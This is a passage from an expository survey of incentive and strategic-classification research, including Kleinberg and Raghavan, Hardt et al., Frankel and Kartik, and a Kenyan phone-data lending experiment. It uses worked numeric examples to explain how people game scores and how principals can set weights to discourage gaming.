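Budde studies the balanced scorecard, a set of financial and other measures that Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed in 1992. He calls a set of measures balanced if the agent cannot change one of them without changing either another measure or the true value. The exam and the old questions are balanced, but the exam and the homework count are not, because drilling raises the exam score and changes nothing else. Budde proves that a balanced set gets a risk-neutral agent to the first-best, and that if no measure in the set duplicates the others, each must have a nonzero rate. The first result also needs the condition about duplicates. Two copies of the same exam are balanced,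 since neither score can change without the other, but they are no better than one copy.

Since every measure is necessary, the principal has a problem if she cannot write one of them into a contract. Customer surveys, for example, may be too informal for a court to rely on. Budde's solution is for the principal to promise a bonus that she pays at her own discretion. The agent will believe the promise only if she would lose more in future by breaking it than she would save now. Suppose the district and the teacher can both see the score on the old questions, but only the exam can go into a contract. A discretionary bonus large enough to cover all of the teacher's first-best effort would be 4. If the district refused to pay it, it would lose the teacher's trust and, with it, 2 units of surplus in every later year. The promise is therefore believable if the district's discount rate is at most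 50 percent a year. If the district pays for the exam by contract and uses the bonus only to make up the difference, the bonus falls to 2, and the promise is believable at discount rates up to 100 percent.

### What extra measures cost

Large rates of opposite sign also expose the agent to a lot of risk. If each score has its own independent error with rσ² = 1, the rates of 2 and −2 impose a risk cost of 4, which equals the entire first-best surplus. The best rates are then 1 and −2/3. The teacher still does some drilling, and the surplus is 2.33, compared with 1.8 when pay depends on the exam alone.

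Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, shows that the principal can get any mix of effort she likes if there are as many measures as tasks and none of the measures is redundant. He adds that if the agent is risk-averse, the principal should aim for exactly the first-best mix only in the special case where the measurement errors fit the agent's costs in a particular way.

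New measures also cost money to collect. In *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007), the principal can either invest in better measurement herself or hire a supervisor, who needs his own incentive to assess carefully. If the supervisor's assessments are precise enough, hiring him tends to be better when the free measure is badly distorted, because even a modest cost advantage then justifies his pay.

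### Which effort can a score bring about?

The linear model asks how much surplus a principal can get. The computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask instead which uses of effort she can bring about at all. Their model has four parts:

- The agent has a fixed budget of effort and divides it among m actions. He spends xⱼ on action j, so an hour spent on one action is an hour lost to the others.
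- The principal observes n features, which are her measures. A unit of action j adds αⱼᵢ, which is never negative, to the total behind feature i. The feature rises with that total, possibly with diminishing returns.
- She announces a rule that turns the features into a single score. The rule must be monotone: doing better on every feature never lowers the score, and there is always some feature that would raise it.
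- The agent wants the highest score he can get, and has no other use for his effort.

The principal wants a particular effort profile, such as all studying and no cheating. A rule induces a profile if that profile is one of the agent's best responses, which again assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test grade and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework grade. An hour of studying adds 2 to both. Whichever grade the student looks at, studying is the slower way to raise it. If there are no diminishing returns, an hour raises the final grade by these amounts:

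| Weight on test | Weight on homework | Studying | Cheating | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/5 | 4/5 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

With equal weights, the student studies, because studying raises both scores while each trick raises only one. Studying is at least as good as cheating when 2(b_T + b_W) ≥ 3b_T, where b_T and b_W are the weights on test and homework, so b_T can be at most twice b_W. The same reasoning for copying shows that b_W can be at most twice b_T. Studying is therefore at least as good as either trick when the ratio of the weights is between 1/2 and 2.

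Now suppose that an hour of studying adds only 1 to each grade. If the student instead spends half an hour cheating and half an hour copying, he adds 1.5 to each. No choice of weights will then make him study, and neither will a more elaborate rule, such as counting only the lower of the two grades.

Online review sites face a similar choice. A restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to record visits, but better food raises both its ratings and its number of visitors. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a site gives restaurants more reason to improve their food if it ranks them by a balance of ratings and visits.

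### Substitutability and the case for linear rules

Kleinberg and Raghavan define the substitutability of action j, written κⱼ, as the least effort that matches everything one unit of the action does for the features. It is the solution to a linear programme, a problem of minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints:

κⱼ = the smallest possible y₁ + … + yₘ,

subject to α₁ᵢy₁ + … + αₘᵢyₘ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature i, with no y below zero.

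Here yₖ is the amount of action k in the replacement. Since an action can always replace itself, κ is never above 1. In the classroom, matching an hour of studying takes 2/3 of an hour of each trick, or 4/3 hours in all, so studying itself is the quickest replacement and κ is 1. If studying adds only 1 to each grade, κ is 2/3.

Some monotone rule can make an action the agent's only activity if and only if the action's κ is 1. The main theorem shows that if some monotone rule induces an effort profile that uses up the budget, then some linear rule also induces it, meaning a weighted sum of the features with no negative weights. Whether such a rule exists depends on which actions the profile includes, not on their proportions, and a computer can quickly find the weights or show that none exist.

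Half of the proof shows that if κ is below 1, a plan that includes any studying is never the student's best under any monotone rule. He can swap each hour of studying for a replacement that takes less time, without lowering any feature, and use the time left over to raise his score.

The other half is to find weights that work whenever κ is 1. The dual of the first linear programme chooses non-negative feature weights that make an hour of studying worth as much as possible, while keeping an hour of any action worth at most 1. By strong duality, the two programmes have the same optimal value. So when κ is 1, there are weights that make an hour of studying worth 1 and an hour of anything else worth no more, which is what the teacher needs. In the classroom example, a weight of 1/4 on each feature makes an hour of studying worth 1 and an hour of each trick worth 3/4.

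If the features have diminishing returns, the teacher must divide each price by how fast that feature is still rising when the student does what she wants. Suppose the test grade is the square root of its total and the student has one hour. The weight on the test must then be between 1.41 and 5.66 times the weight on homework, so with equal weights he would do some copying. The value of κ is still 1. Diminishing returns and budget size affect which weights work, but not whether any do.

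A rule that isn't monotone could pay only for the exact grades that studying produces, much as the district in the first teacher example could pay only for a score of exactly 14. This helps little here when κ is below 1, because the student can produce the same grades with less effort by using the tricks, and will do so if he minds effort at all.

### Wanting two good things at once

The teacher may be able to get students to take either of two good actions but not both. Suppose she wants them to practise problems, which adds 3 to the test grade per hour, and to draft essays, which adds 3 to the homework grade per hour. An hour with a bought summary of the course adds 2 to both grades. If only the test counts, students practise problems, and if only homework counts, they draft essays. Half an hour of each adds 1.5 to both grades, but 45 minutes with the summary does the same, so no monotone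 rule gets students to do both.

Compromising between two sound rules can therefore be a mistake. If one teacher wants to grade only the test and another only the homework, and they settle on equal weights, the students will buy the summary.

When there are many possible actions, it can be hard for a principal to work out which ones to aim for. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that finding the largest set of good actions she can induce together is NP-hard, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. The problem is manageable if there are only a few good actions, or if she can induce all of them together.

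### A new trick

In the original classroom, studying adds 2 to both grades and equal weights work well. A student then discovers a trick, such as a leaked file with all the answers, that adds 3 to both grades. Forty minutes with the file now raises both grades as much as an hour of studying, so κ falls from 1 to 2/3. The teacher can't fix this by changing the weights or using any other monotone rule.

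Less powerful tricks may leave her some choice. In the table, each trick adds 3 per hour to the test grade, but the tricks add different amounts to homework.

| The new trick's effect on homework | κ of studying | Ratios of test weight to homework weight that still work |
|---|---|---|
| No new trick | 1 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 only |
| 2 | 0.89 | none |
| 3 | 0.67 | none |

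Equal weights don't discourage a trick that adds 1.5 to homework, but the teacher can discourage it by counting homework twice as much as the test. If the trick adds more than 1.5, any weights that discourage it also encourage copying.

The most important factor is whether a single trick works on all the measures. Suppose a teacher has ten grades, an hour of studying adds 0.5 to all ten, and each grade has a separate trick that adds 3 to it per hour. Matching an hour of studying on every grade takes 1.67 hours of tricks, so equal weights still get students to study, although each trick is six times as effective as studying on its own grade. But if a single trick added 0.6 per hour to all ten grades, every monotone rule would fail. Adding more measures of the same kind would not help, because the teacher needs one that the trick cannot raise. In the case of the leaked file, she could add an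 oral exam on which studying adds 2 and the file adds nothing. Students study again if the oral exam counts for at least a third of the total and the test and homework count equally.

The collapse is so complete because each hour of an action is as burdensome to the student as the last. Under the quadratic costs of the basic model, he always does some of every action that raises his reward, so the principal gets some studying but never only studying. If only studying has value, a principal who weights the two grades equally and chooses the best rate gets 47 percent of the first-best surplus before the file leaks and 23 percent afterwards.

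### What the principal has to know

To calculate κ, the principal needs a list of everything the agent could do and how each action affects every feature. Kleinberg and Raghavan state this assumption and say that many principal–agent models share it. It is more demanding than it seems, because any action she overlooks is another possible replacement for studying, and leaving it out can make κ look too high but never too low. Finding one combination of tricks that takes less effort than studying therefore proves that her grading scheme fails, but finding none doesn't prove that it works unless she is sure she hasn't missed any actions.

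People's responses are often hard to foresee. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who studied a system that scores families for the risk of child neglect. She argues that parents may avoid food aid and public housing for fear of looking risky, because the score counts a family's past use of public services. A list of ways to deceive the system would not include this response.

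The features in this model also depend only on effort, not on luck, talent or prior knowledge. Under a linear rule with no diminishing returns, a head start on the test does not change a student's choice of effort, since it adds the same amount whatever he does. If returns do diminish, a student who already knows the material gains less from further work on the test, and the rule may need different weights for him than for his classmates.

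Students who are good at different tricks cause a similar problem, which Kleinberg and Raghavan leave for later work. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 5 to one student's test grade, and an hour of copying adds 2.5 to his homework grade. For another student, cheating adds 2.5 and copying adds 5. An hour of studying adds 2 to both grades for either student. The first will study if the test counts for between 0.25 and 0.67 times as much as homework, and the second if it counts for between 1.5 and 4 times as much. These ranges don't overlap, so no single set of weights works for both students, although either would be easy to motivate alone.

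If no measure responds to a useful action, the κ of that action is zero, because doing nothing can replace it without changing any measure. This happens, for example, when an evaluation checks only some of the qualities of an AI system's output.

### Features that affect one another

A measure can also reward work it doesn't record. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) let one feature affect another. A better diet lowers cholesterol, for instance, so a score based on cholesterol gives a patient some reason to eat better. The effect of a change in diet on the score is the sum of its effects along every causal path. Unlike Kleinberg and Raghavan's agent, theirs wants only to pass a threshold at the lowest cost.

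The follower's response depends heavily on the form of his costs. If each unit of effort on a feature costs the same as the last, he can do no better than to put all his effort into the feature with the highest ratio of effect to cost. If each further unit costs more than the last, he spreads his effort over every feature that helps.

Efthymiou and colleagues apply the model to heart disease. The principal is a doctor who would rather see patients change their diet, exercise, smoking and drinking than treat diabetes, high blood fats, high blood pressure or obesity directly. She can observe only those four conditions, so she bases her score on them alone. If she counts only blood pressure, treating it directly adds 1 per unit of effort, and no change of habit adds more than 0.86. A patient who finds every change equally easy, and each further unit of effort no harder than the last, will take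 the medicine. If she counts all four conditions equally, the same patient will change his diet. That adds about 0.85 because, as in the classroom example, it counts towards several measures, while treating any one condition adds 0.25.

These numbers illustrate the model but are not estimates of diet's effect on the heart. Efthymiou and colleagues derived them from a survey that asked experts how likely each link was to be causal, not how strong it was.

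### Agents who are unsure of the rule

Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that keeping a rule secret prevents gaming for long, since people learn about a rule from its decisions, and those who learn first have an advantage over the rest. Efthymiou and colleagues model an agent who estimates how much each feature matters and wants to pass with at least some chosen probability, so he avoids features whose effect he is unsure of. Secrecy helps the principal if it makes him unsure of the effect of gaming, but it can also make him unsure of the effect of real work, which hurts her. If he is too unsure, he may find that no amount of effort makes him confident enough of passing.

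In the heart-disease case, keeping the weights secret does harm, because the less sure patients are of the weights on the four conditions, the smaller the share of their effort they put into healthier habits. A better diet affects all four conditions, so its effect on the score depends on four uncertain weights, while the effect of treating one condition depends on only one.

This result depends on the patient's errors about the four weights being independent. In the classroom, the student knows that the two weights add up to 1, so if he overestimates one he must underestimate the other. An hour of studying adds 2 to his final grade whatever the weights are, but an hour of cheating could add anything from 0 to 3, so a cautious student who doesn't know the weights would study.

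## Scores used to predict or select people who differ in gaming ability

In most of the models so far, the principal uses a measure to motivate the agent to work. When she instead uses it to predict or select, as a lender does with a credit score, the main difficulty is that some people are better at gaming it than others.

### The strategic classification game

Pupils from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose among applicants. Parents who knew this could fill the attic with unread books. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from this example and model it as a Stackelberg game between a Jury, who leads, and a Contestant, who follows:

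- Each person has features x. A true classifier h assigns +1 to people the Jury should accept and −1 to the rest.
- The Jury publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) every possible set of features.
- The Contestant sees f and may change his features from x to y at a cost c(x, y), which both players know.
- The Contestant's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y). The Jury's payoff is the share of people for whom f(y), her decision after the change, equals h(x), the right decision on their original features.

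The Contestant gains 2 from being accepted instead of rejected. His best response is therefore to keep his features if f already accepts him, and otherwise to move to the accepted features with the lowest cost, if that cost is less than 2.

Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with at least 50 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.1. A family will buy up to 19 books to get in. If the school sets the threshold at 50, every family with 31 or more gets in. If it sets the threshold at 69, only families with 50 or more get in, as the school wants. But families with 50 to 68 books have to buy more to get in, even though they already had enough to be the kind of family the school wants.

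The number of books is a case of what Hardt and colleagues call a separable cost, which has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

Under such a cost, the Contestant gets in whenever c₁(x) + 2 is more than the lowest c₂ that f accepts. Nothing else about f affects who gets in, so the Jury loses nothing by accepting everyone whose c₂ is above some threshold. She only has to find that threshold, which she can do quickly from a sample of people whose h she knows, even if h is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn.

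The Jury doesn't need to learn the details of h, but only because gaming prevents her from using them. For example, if a home full of novels predicts success and a home full of equally expensive cookbooks doesn't, parents can present one as the other for free. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic because, for any two sets of features, they make it free to move from one to the other in at least one direction.

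Hardt and colleagues prove that for some other cost functions, getting close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard, even if the Jury knows h for everyone. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers rules that are only locally optimal.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed that a spammer loses revenue by removing a link or a phone number but can easily add words. They calculated how spammers would respond if their true costs differed from those the method assumed. The method's rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. No real spammer responded to either rule, so the test is evidence only that the method tolerates errors in the assumed costs.

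### Why differences between people matter

The school could correct its threshold because every family was willing to buy the same number of books. If rich families will buy more than poorer ones, no single threshold is right for both groups. Suppose a book costs rich families only 0.05, so they will buy up to 39. With a threshold of 69, the school wrongly accepts rich families that started with 30 to 49 books. Raising the threshold to 89 excludes them but also wrongly rejects poorer families that started with 50 to 69.

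Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem with a score that varies smoothly. Here θ will stand for the quality the principal wants to know, no longer for an angle, and γ for a person's gaming ability. The principal gives each person an allocation, such as a credit limit, of

b₀ + bM,

and wants it to be as close as possible to θ. Everyone wants a larger allocation, and inflating the score by g costs a person g²/(2γ). The best response is g = γb, so the score is

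M = θ + γb.

If γ is the same for everyone, the principal can set b = 1 and subtract γ, and every allocation is right. If γ differs between people, subtracting a constant cannot correct every score. Suppose one borrower has θ = 2 and γ = 1, and another has θ = 1 and γ = 3. At b = 1 their scores are 3 and 4, so the worse borrower scores higher. At b = 0.4 their scores are 2.4 and 2.2, which is the right order. The principal can therefore make the scores more informative by giving them less weight.

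Now suppose that θ and γ are independent across the population and each has a variance of 1. Once the principal has chosen the best constant b₀, her mean squared error is

(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The first term arises because she gives quality a weight of b when the weight should be 1. The second is the variance of b²γ, the part of the allocation that comes from gaming.

A naive principal, who has only seen scores from before anyone had a reason to game, sets the weight on scores to b = 1. Her error is 1, the same as if she ignored the scores and gave everyone the same allocation. When she collects new data, the best-fitting weight is only 1/(1 + b²) = 0.5. If she adopts it, people game less and the best-fitting weight rises to 0.8. If she adopts that, it falls to 0.61, and further rounds bring her to about 0.68. This weight is self-consistent because it best fits the data it produces. Her error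 there is about 0.318.

Retraining doesn't always converge. If the standard deviation of gaming ability is 3 instead of 1, the principal ends up alternating between weights of about 0.87 and 0.13. Whenever she uses 0.87, her error is more than five times what it would be if she ignored the scores.

### The case for underreacting

The self-consistent weight still does not minimize the error (1 − b)² + b⁴, which is smallest at b = 0.59, where it is about 0.289. The table divides the error into the part due to information the principal loses because people game and the part due to not using the best-fitting weight for the resulting scores.

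| Weight b | Weight that would fit the resulting data | Lost information | Wrong weight | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At a weight of 0.68, the principal is making the best possible use of the existing scores, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. It also reduces gaming, which benefits her immediately. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below any positive self-consistent one, whatever the correlation between θ and γ, as long as the allocation is linear and the principal cares only about θ.

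To get this benefit, she has to commit to the weight she announces. After she announces 0.59 and people respond, the weight that best fits the data is 0.74, and she would do better in that round by switching to it. But if people expect her to switch, they will game as though she already had, and she ends up back at 0.68.

Frankel and Kartik think a large search engine can keep a commitment to give data less weight than they deserve, because websites adapt to its own rule. A small bank can't do the same. If it underweights credit scores, borrowers will still game them just as much to get loans from other banks, and it will make worse loans than those banks do. A competitive market should therefore end up at the self-consistent weight. Frankel and Kartik suggest the same applies to colleges, where more competition would make admissions less accurate.

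In the example, commitment reduces the error by only 9 percent, but it can reduce it by far more when the people of lowest quality are the best at gaming. Suppose γ falls by slightly more than a quarter of a unit for each unit of θ, with hardly any exceptions. Gaming then narrows the gaps between scores. At b = 2 the gaps are about half as large as they should be, so doubling every score gives almost exactly the right allocations. But the weight that best fits data collected at b = 2 is slightly above 2. Using that weight narrows the gaps further, which makes the best-fitting weight higher still. The only self-consistent weight is close to 4, where everyone has almost the same score and the principal learns almost nothing. The best weight here is also twice the naive one, so underreacting means using less than the self-consistent weight, but not necessarily less than the naive one.

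The advice reverses if the principal values gaming ability enough for its own sake. An employer might want people who prepare well for tests, and a higher b makes scores more informative about γ, even though it makes them less informative about θ. In the example with independent traits, the principal should overreact once gaming ability makes up more than 38 percent of what she values.

### Correcting a formula in advance

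A statistician who knows what gaming costs can correct her formula before publishing it. Hennessy and Goodhart give a general algorithm:

1. Take a candidate set of weights.
2. Work out how each person in the old data would have changed his data if he had faced those weights, and make those changes.
3. Measure how well the candidate weights predict outcomes from the changed data.
4. Repeat this for other candidates and keep the best.

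The correction depends on the form of the costs. If the cost depends on the absolute amount someone adds to a number, everyone adds the same amount, and the statistician only has to lower the intercept. If adding g costs kg²/2 and the prediction gives the number a weight of b, each person adds b/k, so the statistician subtracts b²/k from every prediction.

In other cases, how hard it is to inflate a number may depend on the percentage added. A firm with large accounts can hide an extra million more easily than a small firm can. People with larger true numbers then add more, and the statistician has to lower the slope. Suppose the old data give a slope of 0.75, and someone who faces a slope of b inflates his income by a fraction b. If she keeps 0.75, a borrower with a true income of 100 reports 175 and gets a prediction of 131 instead of 75. If she publishes a slope of 0.5, he reports 150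 and gets a prediction of 75.

Hennessy and Goodhart note that the equation for the corrected slope sometimes has no solution. This can happen when a higher reported number lowers a person's score. Suppose each unit of debt should lower a borrower's score by 0.5, and a penalty of p per reported unit leads him to hide a fraction p of his debts. He then loses p(1 − p) points per unit of true debt, which is at most 0.25, so no penalty achieves the required 0.5. Raising p above 0.5 reduces his loss because he hides more debt.

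These exact corrections assume that everyone has the same gaming ability. When gaming ability varies, the algorithm can't remove all the error, but it still finds the best available rule. In the example with independent traits, it would find the weight of 0.59.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) develops a method of this kind for many behaviours at once and allows for people who differ in gaming ability. The method gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change or that make other behaviours easier to change. Standard methods for simplifying a formula, such as lasso, can do the opposite. Lasso drops weak predictors, so it may keep a strong predictor that people can easily fake and drop a weaker one that is harder to fake.

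One simulation was designed to show how standard methods fail. Its best predictor was also the easiest to fake, and people who scored high on that predictor were ten times better at gaming than the rest. The table gives the average squared error.

| Rule | If nobody games | If people respond to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on old data | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| The same, retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
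| The same, retrained three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| The same, retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Rule that anticipates gaming | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Rule that anticipates gaming, with wrong costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Retraining on all the past data eventually did nearly as well as anticipating gaming, but only after the statistician had published many bad rules. When she retrained on the latest round alone, she never reached a stable rule. If nobody had gamed, the robust rule, which anticipates gaming, would have had more than thirty times the error of ordinary regression (first column). Before adopting the robust rule, a principal therefore needs some evidence that people will game it.

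### When everyone games alike

Since the damage to accuracy comes from differences in gaming, the principal can also reduce that damage by getting everyone to game equally. Gamba and Hennessy found that this is sometimes the best policy in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*. In their model, a lender uses a published formula to predict whether borrowers will repay, and sets interest rates accordingly. In one version, each borrower either inflates his data by a fixed amount or reports it truthfully, and the cost of inflating it differs between borrowers.

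As a simplified example, suppose the correct allocation is 0.8θ, where θ has a variance of 1, and gaming adds exactly 1 to a borrower's score. Gaming costs half of the borrowers 0.5 and the other half 0.9, regardless of their quality. A borrower games if the slope of the allocation rule exceeds his cost.

| Slope | Who games | Mean squared error | Average cost of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nobody | 0.09 | 0 |
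| 0.8 | half of the borrowers | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| just above 0.9 | everyone | 0.01 | 0.7 |

The true slope, 0.8, is the worst of the three because the lender can't tell which borrowers have gamed. At 0.5, nobody games, but she gives too little weight to the differences between borrowers. Just above 0.9, everyone games, so she can subtract the same amount from each borrower, and the slightly too steep slope reduces accuracy very little. Gamba and Hennessy similarly find that the lender should publish a slope below the true one when the true slope is low, to discourage gaming, and above it when the true slope is high, so that everyone games.

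This is consistent with Frankel and Kartik's model, in which people can always game a little more. When gaming is a yes-or-no choice, everyone who games adds the same amount, so a steep slope removes the differences in how much people game. With Frankel and Kartik's quadratic costs, a steeper slope always widens those differences. Gamba and Hennessy also tried quadratic costs and found that the lender gained almost nothing from commitment, probably because they gave every borrower the same cost in their numerical examples with these costs.

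A lender who cares only about accuracy will choose the most accurate rule in the table, even though it is also the most wasteful. Under that rule, each borrower spends 0.7 on gaming that gains them no advantage over other borrowers.

### Phone data in Kenya

Lenders in many developing countries base loan limits on how people use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. Björkegren and colleagues tested their method on 1,557 people in Kenya in an experiment that imitated such a lender. Participants installed an app that recorded their calls, texts and use of other apps, and offered them a new challenge each week.

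*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), a later version of the study, describes the design in its online appendix. In control weeks, participants received 50 shillings for accepting a challenge that required nothing of them. In other weeks, the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent after 6 p.m. The researchers drew the rate at random, and some participants lost money for each call or text instead. The researchers compared these weeks with the control weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

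The number of texts sent was by far the easiest behaviour to change. According to the estimated costs, a payment of one US cent per text would lead a typical participant to send roughly 29 more texts a week, while the same payment per call would add only about two calls. Receiving more calls was about twice as costly as making them. More complicated patterns, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were much harder to change.

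The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners or intelligent. They randomly assigned each participant to a standard rule or to one designed to account for gaming. They also randomised whether participants saw the rule. Those who did were given the formula in plain words and sliders showing how much they would earn by changing their behaviour.

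Björkegren and colleagues reported in 2020 that disclosing the rule made standard predictions 23 percent worse on average, but made predictions from the robust rules only about 8 percent worse. People therefore responded to a formula they could read, and a lender who anticipated this kept most of her accuracy.

The gain from the robust rule varied with the outcome being predicted. The appendix gives errors for the final standard and robust rules, calculated from the estimated costs rather than measured directly. For income, disclosure raises the standard rule's error from 3.57 to 3.88 dollars, but the robust rule's only from 3.58 to 3.59. For intelligence, disclosure raises the standard rule's error by 0.3 percent, so there is almost nothing to correct.

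A lender can't always run months of experiments to learn these costs, so the researchers also tried asking people how they would respond to payments. The answers were a poor guide to the size of the costs, implying that calls were about 1.4 times as costly to change as texts, when the experimental estimate was about 14 times. Even so, a survey-based rule for predicting income would have an error of $3.64 after disclosure, achieving most of the improvement over the standard rule.

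The experiment is limited evidence about lending. The stakes were about 10 dollars a week at most, and participants had only days to respond. Real borrowers have more to gain and more time to share tricks. The analysis also includes only the weeks in which participants accepted the challenge and uploaded their data.

### Who bears the cost

Even when a statistician corrects for gaming perfectly, people still spend resources on it. She can reduce this waste by keeping her weights small, because with quadratic costs each person's spending on gaming is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression, which penalizes this sum to avoid fitting noise in the data, therefore also reduces gaming. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will shrink her weights less than a planner who also counts what people spend. Averaging several formulas also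 helps. If one formula gives a weight of 1 to income alone and another gives a weight of 1 to savings alone, a borrower facing their average spends half as much on gaming as one facing either formula.

In the example with independent traits, suppose average gaming ability is 1, so people spend an average of b²/2 on gaming. If the principal minimizes the sum of her squared error and this average spending, her best weight falls from 0.59 to exactly 0.5. Her squared error rises from 0.289 to 0.313, but average spending falls from 0.174 to 0.125.

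An average also doesn't show how much each family pays. When the school raised its threshold to 69 books, families that already had that many paid nothing, while those with exactly 50 paid 1.9 to get the place they deserved. The "social burden" of a rule is the least that qualified people must spend to be accepted. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) instead counts what qualified people actually spend. The two measures can differ a great deal. A poor family with 60 books would have to spend 2.9 on 29 more to meet the threshold of 89 that the school set with rich families in mind. It gives up and spends nothing, so actual spending leaves out the family that the rule hurts most.

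### When people can also improve

The models above treat every response to the score as gaming, but some responses raise V itself. Suppose each person can also improve his quality by e at a cost of e²/2. He chooses e = b, so everyone improves equally and the principal's predictions are as accurate as before. If she values the improvement, she has a reason to raise b. In the example with independent traits, she should raise b above the self-consistent weight of 0.68 if a unit of improvement is worth more to her than about 0.64 units of squared error. Frankel and Kartik similarly note that their advice may reverse if the principal wants people to achieve higher scores.

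People may also differ in how easily they improve. If this varies as much as gaming ability and the two are unrelated, high scores partly reflect real improvement, so the self-consistent weight rises from 0.68 to 0.74. A principal who cares only about accuracy should still underreact, using a weight of about 0.61.

Under thresholds, by contrast, people may not improve at all if gaming is cheap enough, as in the simulated promotions described earlier.

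Björkegren and colleagues leave out behaviours that affect the outcome, so a lender who applied their method to savings would treat every extra deposit as manipulation. They cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people listed the hope of a larger loan among their top five reasons for saving in digital accounts. Some of those savers may only be moving money to look creditworthy, but others will have more money to repay the loan.

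## What the two players are assumed to know and want

In the game described at the start, the agent knows the rule, and the principal knows every action he could take in response. She moves once, before he does. He then picks exactly the action that leaves him best off, caring only about his pay and his effort. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice, and when one does, the best rule is often different.

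### Keeping the weights secret

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) turns this idea into a model. The principal can measure two tasks, such as teaching maths and teaching language, and wants a balance between them. The teacher finds one subject easier, but the principal doesn't know which.

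Suppose that a unit of effort on a teacher's harder subject tires him as much as 1.2 units on the easier one, and that his cost of effort is half the square of the total, measured in easier-subject units. If both exams pay the same, he teaches only the easier subject. If the principal knew that he preferred maths, she could pay 1.2 times as much for language, which would leave him indifferent between the subjects, and then ask him to put equal effort into each. Since she doesn't know, she might offer this contract alongside one that pays 1.2 times as much for maths, and let teachers choose. But a teacher who prefers maths would take the contract that pays more for maths and teach nothing else. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of public linear contracts gets both kinds of teacher to teach both subjects.

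Now suppose she announces that a coin toss at the end of the year will decide which exam counts. She will pay b per point on that exam and nothing on the other. A teacher who has taught mostly maths will earn little if language comes up. If he dislikes risk, an extra unit of pay is worth more to him in that case, so teaching some language works as insurance. He shifts effort towards language until an extra unit of pay is worth 1.2 times as much to him when language comes up as when maths does. Under the usual assumption about risk aversion, this happens when

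easier subject − harder subject = ln(1.2)/(rb),

where r is again his aversion to risk. The table shows the results for b = 1 when the exams are exact and the true value is the smaller of the two amounts taught.

| | Easier subject | Harder subject | What the principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.103 |
| Coin toss, r = 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.082 |
| Coin toss, r = 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.060 |
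| Coin toss, r = 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.016 |

The best public menu of linear contracts gets balanced teaching from only one kind of teacher and leaves her with 0.018. The coin toss is therefore much better when the teacher strongly dislikes risk, and slightly worse at r = 1. If r is below 0.4, the teacher ignores the harder subject even with the coin toss.

Ederer and colleagues prove that openness is better if the principal knows which subject the agent finds easier, if he finds both equally easy, if he minds risk too little, or if she cares too little about balance. Secrecy also makes his pay depend more on luck. If the two exams have independent errors, paying b on one of them gives his pay twice the variance that paying b/2 on each would. Secrecy therefore does best when the exams are precise or their errors are positively correlated. It also does well when the agent only slightly prefers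 one subject, because a little risk is then enough to balance his effort.

All these comparisons are with linear pay. In principle, a public nonlinear rule could give the teacher the same incentives as the coin toss at a lower cost, since he would not bear the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prefer the coin toss because such a rule would be complicated to write and hard for the agent to understand.

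Secret weights can leak. If the district tosses the coin in September and word gets out that maths won, every teacher will teach only maths. Tossing the coin after the teaching prevents this, even if the odds are public. Ederer and colleagues find that effort is more balanced still if the principal doesn't commit to a coin and instead chooses the weights after seeing the scores. She will want to pay less, so she will tend to put the higher rate on the weaker score, and a teacher who expects this has a further reason to raise that score. Leaks are a more serious problem for a fixed secret formula because people can learn it from the decisions it produces, as Kleinberg and Raghavan warned.

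Secret weights can only balance tasks that the principal can measure. If neither exam tests reasoning, not knowing which exam will count gives the teacher no reason to teach it.

### Actions the principal has not thought of

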